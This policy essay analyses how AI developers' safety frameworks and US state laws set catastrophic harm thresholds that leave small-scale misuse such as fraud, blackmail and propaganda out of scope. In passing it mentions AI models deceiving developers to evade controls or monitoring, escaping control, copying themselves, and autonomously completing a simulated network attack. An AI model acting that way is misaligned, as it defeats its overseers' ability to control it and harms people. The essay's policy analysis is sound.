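# Small-scale AI misuse below catastrophic thresholds: how to judge and repair safety commitments

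## Catastrophic triggers and incremental misuse: the basic ideas

Most published safety commitments are written to address rare catastrophes, such as a person with little training building a biological weapon with step-by-step help from a chatbot. Everyday misuse is more like a swindler using a language model to write his letters, or a blackmailer using an image model to make the picture. No single case is a national emergency, but this kind of misuse can harm a great many people.

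Several AI companies and some legislators have tied their strongest safety duties to harm on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. A trigger is the condition that brings such a duty into force. A catastrophic trigger is one that can be met only by very large harm or by a capability that could cause it. Incremental misuse is deliberate harmful use in which each act falls below the trigger but the total harm may be large.

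Such misuse clearly happens, but its total scale is much less certain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe AI-generated scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented. They add that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited.

### If-then commitments and the Seoul summit

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities or risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This count comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison that the research non-profit METR keeps up to date.

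Most of these documents are built around an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development until it does. In his example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and to keep the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even store the model.

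This form is attractive because people who disagree about the future can sign the same commitment. Someone who thinks the capability will arrive next year expects to need costly safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than some tests. But this works only while X is something that models cannot yet do. If X is "can write a convincing email", every current model already meets the condition, so the commitment is no longer conditional in practice. Everyday misuse therefore fits the form badly, however important it may be.

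A company can also withdraw a commitment. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, though it lowered none of its existing mitigations. The company argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

Governments took up the format at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". The companies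 also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below the thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), 27 nations agreed before the summit closed to work on shared thresholds of their own.

The unofficial copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "severe". It gives no sum of money or number of deaths, and no rule that each incident must be judged on its own. Signatories may define their thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. A company could therefore have declared, consistently with what it signed,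 that a model that contributes to billions of dollars of fraud in a year poses an intolerable risk.

Before Seoul, Anthropic's 2023 policy had set a far higher scale, defining catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage "directly caused" by an AI model. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) objected that the company had given no rigorous justification for these numbers. She also objected to applying the threshold to each model separately, since several models that each fall below it might together exceed it.

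### What a threshold can measure

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes four kinds of threshold, based on training compute, model capabilities, estimated risk, or outcomes that the developer regards as intolerable. The contrast between capability and harm matters most for incremental misuse. A capability threshold is a trigger defined by something a model can do, while a harm threshold is defined by an amount of damage or a number of deaths or injuries, whether expected or actual.

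In principle, a harm threshold is more direct than a capability threshold. Aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have long records and know how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable record. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this as a main reason why companies have mostly settled on capabilities, which they can test before release. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. However, a capability test can miss how people will use the system after release.

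A capability threshold usually has a harm threshold behind it, because developers choose the capability by working backwards from a harm they fear. A framework that states no dollar figure may therefore still depend on one. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, works backwards explicitly. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion, and then described the capabilities that would create them. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

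Karnofsky starts from a principle more general than his figures, that mitigations should reduce expected damage by enough to outweigh their downsides, including delayed or restricted benefits. Expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success, so it is the same whether the damage arrives in one afternoon or over a year. The timing matters, however, if the criterion requires "a catastrophe". Karnofsky does not apply that requirement strictly. For AI that speeds up the discovery of software vulnerabilities, he argues from annual damages, summed over many attacks, that could reach tens of billions of dollars. He calls the case for that trigger probably weaker than for some of the others.

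Choosing what to measure doesn't settle whether to add up the damage from different incidents. A short formula shows the difference this second choice makes. Let h₁, h₂, … hₙ be the damage done by each incident in a year, and let T be the threshold.

- Under a single-incident rule, the trigger is met when the largest hᵢ exceeds T.
- Under an aggregate trigger with a period of one year, it is met when h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ exceeds T.

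California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, sets its catastrophic threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

### An invented fraud trade

Suppose thieves use AI to write messages and imitate voices, and carry out 400,000 thefts a year at an average of $5,000 each (these figures are invented). They take $2 billion a year in total, though no single theft comes near $1 billion.

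Suppose T is $1 billion. Under a single-incident rule, the average theft is 1/200,000 of the threshold, so the thefts could continue for a century without reaching it. Under an aggregate trigger, the same thefts, causing the same harm, would reach the threshold at the 200,000th theft, around the end of June if the thieves work at a steady pace.

However, the $2 billion is the total the thieves stole, including what they would have stolen with older methods. AI adds only the counterfactual uplift, which is the harm that occurs with the AI system minus the harm that would have occurred without it. Here the uplift might be most of the $2 billion or very little of it.

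Adding up incidents also requires deciding which developers' incidents to count together. If the thieves spread their work evenly over ten developers' models, each developer's share is $200 million, and none meets a $1 billion aggregate trigger that counts only its own models. This is Kasirzadeh's objection about several models, applied to ordinary crime. An aggregate trigger written company by company can therefore leave the same gap as a single-incident rule.

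### Three forms of incremental misuse

Harm can stay below a trigger in more than one way, and a drafter who considers only fraud will miss some of them.

- Many unconnected users each do a little: thousands of swindlers who have never met each have a chatbot write love letters to lonely strangers.
- One actor divides a harmful project into small parts: a criminal asks for ransomware one innocent-looking function at a time, from several accounts.
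- Misuse continues without a clear start or end: a propaganda office keeps a few hundred invented people arguing on local news sites, year after year.

When the swindlers are unconnected, an investigator who examines each incident misses only the total harm. The harms are separate, and the only question is whether anyone has a duty to add them up.

The divided ransomware project differs in that its parts are small, but the finished program could shut down a chain of hospitals. That would easily meet a single-incident rule, but only after the damage was done. The weakness is in any earlier check that covers only one request, one account or one model at a time. Kasirzadeh raises the possibility that adversaries will combine models that have each passed as safe to produce a harmful result that none of them would have produced alone. An aggregate harm threshold would do little to prevent this,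 because a developer would have to connect the requests before the harm occurs.

Whether a single-incident rule covers the propaganda case depends on what counts as an "incident". The rule might apply if a regulator treats the entire campaign as one incident, but it never will if the regulator treats each post as a separate one. A law or framework that measures incidents without defining them leaves that choice to whoever counts them, and a company counting its own incidents has an interest in the result.

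Real misuse will often mix these forms. One gang might commit 50,000 of the 400,000 thefts, using tools it built piece by piece.

### Harm that accumulates and harm that only repeats

Small harms can be dangerous because they add up, and also because each one makes the next worse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops the second idea for existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover.

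She uses "decisive" to describe the conventional picture, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, ends or cripples civilisation. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and explicitly excludes combinations of events that are bad in total. A single-incident rule makes a similar exclusion, although Ord was defining a term, not drafting a regulation.

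Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken the systems on which societies depend, until a triggering event, perhaps a modest one, causes a collapse. A disturbance in one place spreads through the links between systems, grows through feedback, and at some tipping point produces an abrupt change out of proportion to the event that set it off. She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Forged media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals have turned household devices against power grids, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these problems makes the others harder to repair. Kasirzadeh does not estimate how likely such a course is, and she leaves open where the critical thresholds would lie.

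The invented fraud trade, as described, repeats harm but does not accumulate it in her sense. The 400,000th theft costs the same $5,000 as the first, so the total after n thefts is n × $5,000, and the losses stop growing if the thieves stop. Harm accumulates only when earlier harm changes the effect of later harm. Suppose that after some years of cloned voices, people no longer believe any call from their bank and so ignore a genuine warning during an attack on the payment system. The thefts would then have contributed to a loss that a tally of stolen money would not include.

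Repetition and accumulation call for different remedies. A trigger based on total dollar losses suits repetition, because the harm is the sum of the losses. It suits accumulation poorly, because the total may still look modest when trust is close to collapsing, so someone would have to monitor the condition of the banks or public trust directly. Much incremental misuse is probably only repetition, but a loss of $2 billion a year is serious even if it never leads to a collapse.

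### Ignored, or handled by other means?

Theft is a crime whatever tool the thief uses, and a developer can close a swindler's account without consulting its safety framework, so a trigger at $1 billion per incident does not show that anyone has neglected fraud. Karnofsky gives two reasons for keeping such cases out of if-then commitments. First, a developer should adopt a quick, cheap mitigation as soon as the risk looks plausible, without waiting for a trigger. Second, defenders adapt, and early frauds might lead banks to invest in detection, perhaps with the same kind of AI, before the losses grow too large. This second reason is a prediction about banks that could be wrong, and it would be much weaker if losses kept rising for years after the first wave.

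Kasirzadeh worries about the opposite error. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. Yet in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) argues that extinction has dominated public debate, which may persuade people that safeguards matter only in extreme situations. Her argument applies only partly to a $1 billion trigger, which is far below extinction. The review also suggests that researchers have not ignored ordinary harms. Any neglect is more likely to concern who has a duty to act.

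Here it matters whether misuse below the trigger is ignored or handled by other means. Criminal law binds the thief, usually after the theft, and a bank's refund helps the victim but doesn't change the model. A trigger in a safety commitment binds the developer, and can do so before release. If the other means keep losses low, a lower trigger would add cost and might draw testers away from weapons and attacks on infrastructure. If they don't, the thieves can go on taking $2 billion a year even if every developer fully keeps its commitments.

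## Find the trigger in a company's safety framework

Few safety frameworks state their trigger in a single sentence, so a reader usually has to assemble it from a list of risks, a table of capabilities and a definition or two. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, is about "severe harm". The rest of the framework depends on its first footnote, which defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

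Six questions are enough to find the trigger in most frameworks.

1. Which harms are in scope? Look for the list of risk categories, and for any test that a risk must pass before the company adds it. A harm outside the list triggers nothing, however large it grows.
2. How large must the harm be? There may be a figure, or only an adjective such as "catastrophic".
3. Does the size refer to one event or to a total? Words such as "single incident" or "collectively" settle this. Where there are none, the company decides case by case.
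4. How fast must the harm arrive? A company may cover only harm that people feel at once or that nobody can repair.
5. Compared with what? A company that counts only counterfactual uplift needs a baseline, often the tools of some past year. The later the year, the less counts as uplift, because the baseline already includes more help from AI.
6. What must the company do once a model meets the trigger? Look also for who decides that the model has met it, and for clauses that let the company do less.

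### Which versions are in force

Frameworks change so often that a summary from last year may describe rules that no longer exist. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026, ending with version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

OpenAI's main framework is older, and its status is less clear. Version 2 dates from 15 April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes the rewrite as a way to bring together the company's monitoring, alignment and security safeguards across training and deployment. It proposes no change to how large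 or sudden a harm must be to fall in scope.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its April 2025 framework by December 2026. When it declared on 1 September that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 version. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* showed that the company was still working on a framework for its training practices. OpenAI also kept using the old levels. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the same rating for another model on 5 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new processes, including safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about how much risk a model poses.

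In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. The framework still requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI published the safeguards for Astra in a separate post, so a reader can no longer learn from the framework alone what the company must do at that level.

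In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. According to OpenAI (2026), the older document remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks and covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anyone judging OpenAI's commitments therefore has to read both.

The table below gives the answers for OpenAI's two frameworks, for Anthropic's, and for Google DeepMind's cyber threshold. The wording of Google DeepMind's threshold comes from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which compares the three companies.

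| Question | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) | Google DeepMind, cyber threshold (version 3.0, September 2025), from Anterola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in scope | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research | "High impact" cyberattacks |
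| Size | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | No figure; examples are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems | "Severe scale", with no figure |
| One event or total | No general rule | The figures apply to a single incident | No general rule | Additional expected harm; no rule on adding attacks together |
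| Speed | "Instantaneous or irremediable" | No such test | No general test; the sabotage threshold concerns irreversible effects | No such test |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | For biological and chemical weapons, tools available in 2021 | For novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023 | A world without generative AI |
| Duty | At High, sufficient safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | No release while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level | The company's own planned protections and public risk reports; stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone | Stronger safety, security or governance measures |

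OpenAI's two documents set very different thresholds for harm. An attack that cost $5 billion in one day would far exceed the $1 billion figure in the governance framework but would be a small fraction of the "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework. A statement that some misuse is "below OpenAI's threshold" is therefore unclear unless the speaker names the document.

Anthropic has replaced its numerical definition of "catastrophic risk" with a description. Its 2023 policy used much the same scale as OpenAI uses now. Anthropic now uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with statutory figures in separate compliance documents. Its thresholds concern weapons, sabotage and automated research, so none would cover a slow loss of public trust caused by fraud. The new wording might seem to include such slow damage, since global systems can destabilise over years.

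The duties also depend on people's judgement. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk.

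### Why slow, repairable harm fails the test

OpenAI's fourth answer, "instantaneous or irremediable", does the most to keep incremental misuse out of scope. The phrase is the last of five criteria. OpenAI tracks a capability, which means testing for it before release and preparing safeguards, only if the risk meets all five:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
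- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the scale in the footnote.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

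OpenAI says it drew these criteria partly from Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Anthropic's policy doesn't apply an equivalent test to its whole scope, although its sabotage threshold concerns systems that could "irreversibly and substantially" raise the odds of a later catastrophe. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold doesn't mention speed or repair.

The structure of the rule matters more than any single word in it. In symbols, a risk is in scope when

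P and M and S and N and (I or R),

where I stands for instantaneous, R for irremediable, and the other letters for the first four criteria. A risk that is neither instantaneous nor irremediable makes the bracket false, and the whole condition with it. Its size cannot compensate, because size appears only in S.

If the invented fraud trade grew to 60 million thefts a year at $5,000 each, thieves would take $300 billion a year, which is severe by OpenAI's figure. To apply the criteria, a reader has to choose what counts as the "outcome".

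1. Suppose the outcome is one theft. The victim feels the loss at once, but $5,000 is nowhere near severe.
2. Suppose the outcome is the whole year's thefts. The total is severe, but it reaches that size only over many months, so nobody feels the severe harm immediately.
3. The yearly total could still qualify as irremediable. However, banks can refund customers, the police can arrest thieves, and a developer can close accounts. Feasible remedies exist, so the harm is not inevitable.

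The fraud fails at least one criterion whichever outcome the reader chooses. It would still fail if the losses doubled, because the thieves would still take the money gradually and the banks could still refund it. Being an old crime doesn't exclude fraud, because OpenAI's "net new" criterion allows for old crimes at a new scale or a much lower cost, and cheap mass fraud might well meet it.

Slow harm can meet OpenAI's criterion if nobody can repair it. An engineered disease might take months to kill most of its victims, but no one can recall it after release. Deaths from repeated misuse are harder to classify. If blackmailers with AI-made pictures drove several thousand people to suicide over ten years, the harm would look irremediable because no one can undo a death. But OpenAI's wording concerns harms that become inevitable "once realized", which fits a chain of consequences that nobody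 can stop. The police could stop the blackmailers before the next death, so on that reading the case would not meet the criterion. A drafter who borrows this criterion should say which reading applies.

OpenAI's criteria exclude whole categories of risk, but repeated small harms count to some extent within the categories it tracks. For cyberattacks, the High level covers models that could automate existing attacks and increase their volume. For biological and chemical weapons, it concerns the frequency of attacks as well as their likelihood. A thief who uses a model to break into a bank's servers is therefore using a tracked capability, while one who uses it to imitate a customer's daughter on the phone is not, even if both steal the same amount.

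The same document adds small crimes together in one of its definitions. OpenAI is researching, but does not yet track, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human control, which it defines to include committing illegal activities that "collectively constitute causing severe harm". OpenAI was evidently able to draft this clause for crimes that a model commits to sustain itself, but the document has no matching clause for crimes that thousands of people commit with a model's help.

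### Persuasion leaves, manipulation enters

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category in its safety framework until April 2025. In the first version, the top level, Critical, described a model whose content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Everyday propaganda falls far below that level. An office that runs a few hundred fake personas on local news sites, for example, doesn't need a model that persuasive.

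OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the risks did not fit the new criteria and many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as laws and technical standards for labelling the origin of AI-made content. The company moved the subject to its rules for users and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

The first reason is less informative than it sounds, because OpenAI adopted the criteria and removed the category in the same revision. OpenAI also doesn't explain which criterion persuasion fails. Voters would feel the result of a manipulated election immediately and might be unable to reverse it, so persuasion doesn't clearly fail the fifth criterion. It more likely fails the severity criterion, because the harm from a corrupted election isn't naturally measured in deaths or dollars.

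In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that persuasion calls for some response from society but argues that OpenAI must still do its part. He also had o3, one of OpenAI's models, assess the company's argument. Its answer was that the argument was logically coherent but strategically unconvincing, and that OpenAI should restore persuasion at least as a subject of research. A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence, but OpenAI could have taken this middle course in the same revision, which created a list of research categories and left persuasion off it.

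In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework as a risk with its own threshold.

OpenAI took up manipulation again in its governance framework of May 2026, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The definition expressly includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing a model beforehand.

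A test before release can show that a model writes persuasive articles, but not that a propaganda office will publish 10,000 of them under false names. But monitoring can have a trigger too. A company could promise to take stated measures once it finds a certain number of accounts used in one campaign, or a campaign that has lasted a certain time. OpenAI's governance framework covers manipulation but sets no such trigger, so a reader who looked only at the list of categories would overestimate the commitment.

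### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

A company can also drop a category before setting a threshold for it. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic named the automation of sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a possible source of serious risk, but said the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, without settling either point, as Anterola and colleagues found. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, but under this policy no test result would require it to add safeguards.

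Anthropic says it keeps the list short so that the policy stays focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts for other concerns. This general reason doesn't explain why the list leaves out cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind both include in theirs.

Two models released in April 2026 show the effect of this omission. In the test, an AI agent had to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network by itself. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. No earlier model had completed the whole attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 triggered OpenAI's safeguards, but Anthropic had no threshold for Mythos Preview to meet.

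Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with confidence. For 2 successes in 10, Anterola and colleagues give an interval of roughly 3% to 56% for the true success rate. The same method gives about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10, so the two ranges overlap widely. An earlier evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute put Mythos Preview lower, at 3 in 10. But both models averaged about 22 steps, and the argument doesn't depend on Mythos Preview being the better attacker. The two models showed broadly similar abilities on this test, but they led to different consequences because their makers had written different documents.

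A company can restrict access, filter requests or watch for abuse even when no threshold requires it to, so the absence of such a requirement doesn't show that Anthropic released Mythos Preview without protection. But a company can later relax a voluntary precaution without breaking a commitment, and outsiders have no published condition to check it against.

The omission also matters for misuse far below the catastrophic level. An agent that can take over a company's network unaided is useful to ransomware gangs, whose victims usually lose far less than $1 billion. Safeguards that block such an agent protect a dental practice as well as a power grid, because they need not depend on the target's size. A capability threshold for cyberattacks can therefore reduce a good deal of ordinary crime, even though the company wrote it to prevent a catastrophe.

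How much a safety commitment reduces misuse depends on how its trigger is worded. OpenAI's High level applies when a model can automate cyberattacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of software flaws. Google DeepMind's level applies when a model gives enough help with "high impact" cyberattacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues judge that the two describe roughly the same harm, but point out that a model could meet OpenAI's condition, which measures ability, without yet meeting Google DeepMind's, which measures consequences.

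Google DeepMind's phrase also leaves unclear whether the harm from many small attacks can be added together. Expected harm is a sum over possible attacks, so thousands of modest ones could in principle reach a "severe scale" together, but the words "high impact" suggest that each attack must be large. A company could include ransomware against small firms just by deleting or defining those two words.

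### Is the scope too narrow?

In February 2025, two months before OpenAI dropped persuasion, five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley criticised the capability-based approach as a whole. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies risk neglecting the hazards of present systems when they look mainly for advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities. The researchers note that ordinary models can already do damage, especially when combined with smaller specialised tools, and that slow effects such as the decline of democratic norms fit no capability category. Leaving these effects out also makes the industry less accountable for them.

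A November 2024 draft of the paper covered only malicious uses that depend on dangerous capabilities. After workshops and new drafts of European rules, the researchers concluded that the most probable insidious risks would come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical fields. They widened their definition of intolerable risk to include severe harm to human rights, economic loss and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". Their categories include persuasion, discrimination and sexual images made without consent.

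Only part of this concerns incremental misuse. Discrimination by a hiring system, for instance, usually involves no malicious user. The wide definition is also hard to apply consistently. Under the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but two honest assessors could disagree indefinitely about whether a change in values is unwelcome. OpenAI's measurability criterion avoids that problem, whatever its other effects. Raman and colleagues also concede that AI-generated misinformation, their main present-day example, was arguably not yet intolerable.

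The companies answer that special effort should go where mistakes are hardest to correct. In a footnote, OpenAI defends its high bar as giving the most severe risks attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and adds that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. In another footnote, it explains that a company learns about existing dangers from past releases, but may need safeguards against some severe harms before they have ever happened. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the narrower list as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

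This is a persuasive case for testing before release. A developer that underestimates fraud can improve its filters next month, but it can't undo having helped someone start a pandemic. However, the rarer event doesn't always have the larger expected loss. Suppose a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $500 million a year, a quarter of what the original fraud trade takes. The companies' argument therefore rests mainly on irreversibility, and it is strongest when the loss is in lives.

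It is a much weaker reason to have no trigger after release. A fraud wave is less dangerous than a pandemic partly because people can respond to it, and a duty to respond would make a response more likely. OpenAI's criterion excludes harms that could feasibly be remedied, even if nobody remedies them. If banks could refund the victims and developers could block the thieves, but neither does, the thefts stay out of scope year after year.

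## Find the trigger in a law

The figures in OpenAI's governance framework match those in California's Senate Bill 53. A gap in the wording of a statutory trigger can do more damage than one in a company's own trigger, which the company can replace whenever it likes. The statutory trigger binds every developer the law covers and stays in force until a legislature changes it.

Statutes also take more work to read because the harm usually appears in a defined term near the beginning, while the duties come in later sections that use the term. One definition can therefore control several duties, some of which apply before a release and others only after something has gone wrong.

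### California's Senate Bill 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Its central term is "catastrophic risk". In the unofficial text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, "arising from a single incident". In that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

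- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The words "arising from a single incident" probably apply to deaths as well as property damage. A lawyer might argue that they apply only to property, because they come straight after the property figure, and that deaths can be added up across incidents. But the list of three kinds of conduct depends on the same phrase. If the phrase didn't apply to deaths, the list wouldn't either, and the law would cover 51 deaths from anything to which a model had materially contributed.

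Most of the duties concern the possibility of a catastrophe, so they apply before anyone is hurt. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must summarise its assessments of those risks when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The law allows "multiple-tiered thresholds" for dangerous capabilities, so a company may add lower levels but doesn't have to.

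A separate term, "critical safety incident", controls what a developer must report. The developer has 15 days from discovering any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

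Only the rule on deception can apply when no harm has occurred. The rules on weights and on loss of control require just one injured person, so California does cover some incidents with fewer than 50 casualties. But these low thresholds apply only to unusual causes, and a swindler with an ordinary subscription doesn't need to steal a model or lose control of one. Even if he stole the weights and used them to empty a thousand bank accounts, the rule on weights would not apply, because it covers bodily injury and not lost money.

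Nothing in SB 53 lets a regulator add incidents together to reach either figure. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report containing "anonymized and aggregated information", but only about critical safety incidents, so small thefts will not appear in it. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but it does not have to consider whether $1 billion is the right amount.

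### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The legislature passed a different version in 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. In the compromise that followed, California's wording replaced much of the bill.

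The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026), printed in January, defines catastrophic risk as SB 53 does and lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Developers must report incidents faster than under SB 53, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion. The bill also leaves every duty under other laws in place, so a developer can't use the RAISE Act as a defence against them.

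New York also has no rule for adding incidents together, but its regulator has more discretion. From 2028, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will write a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the law, which may include a different harm figure. The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It might use this power to ask developers how many accounts they close for fraud each year. That would produce a yearly total without changing the trigger, though a developer could object that the law is about catastrophic risk, not fraud.

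The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copied the definitions too, including the figures, the three kinds of conduct and the single-incident rule. It gives developers 72 hours to report. These details come from the engrossed text of SB 315, a stage before the final Act.

The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required such audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the enacted law doesn't. Auditors under the Illinois law will check whether a company complies with its duties and follows its own framework. This should make the company's commitments more reliable, but it doesn't widen them, because the framework only has to deal with catastrophic risk.

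Federal legislation could affect the Illinois law without repealing it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the signed Illinois Act lets developers satisfy corresponding state requirements by meeting designated federal requirements that are equivalent or stricter.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets no numerical threshold for harm. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, belongs in this class. The provider of such a model must assess and mitigate systemic risks whether or not anyone has been harmed.

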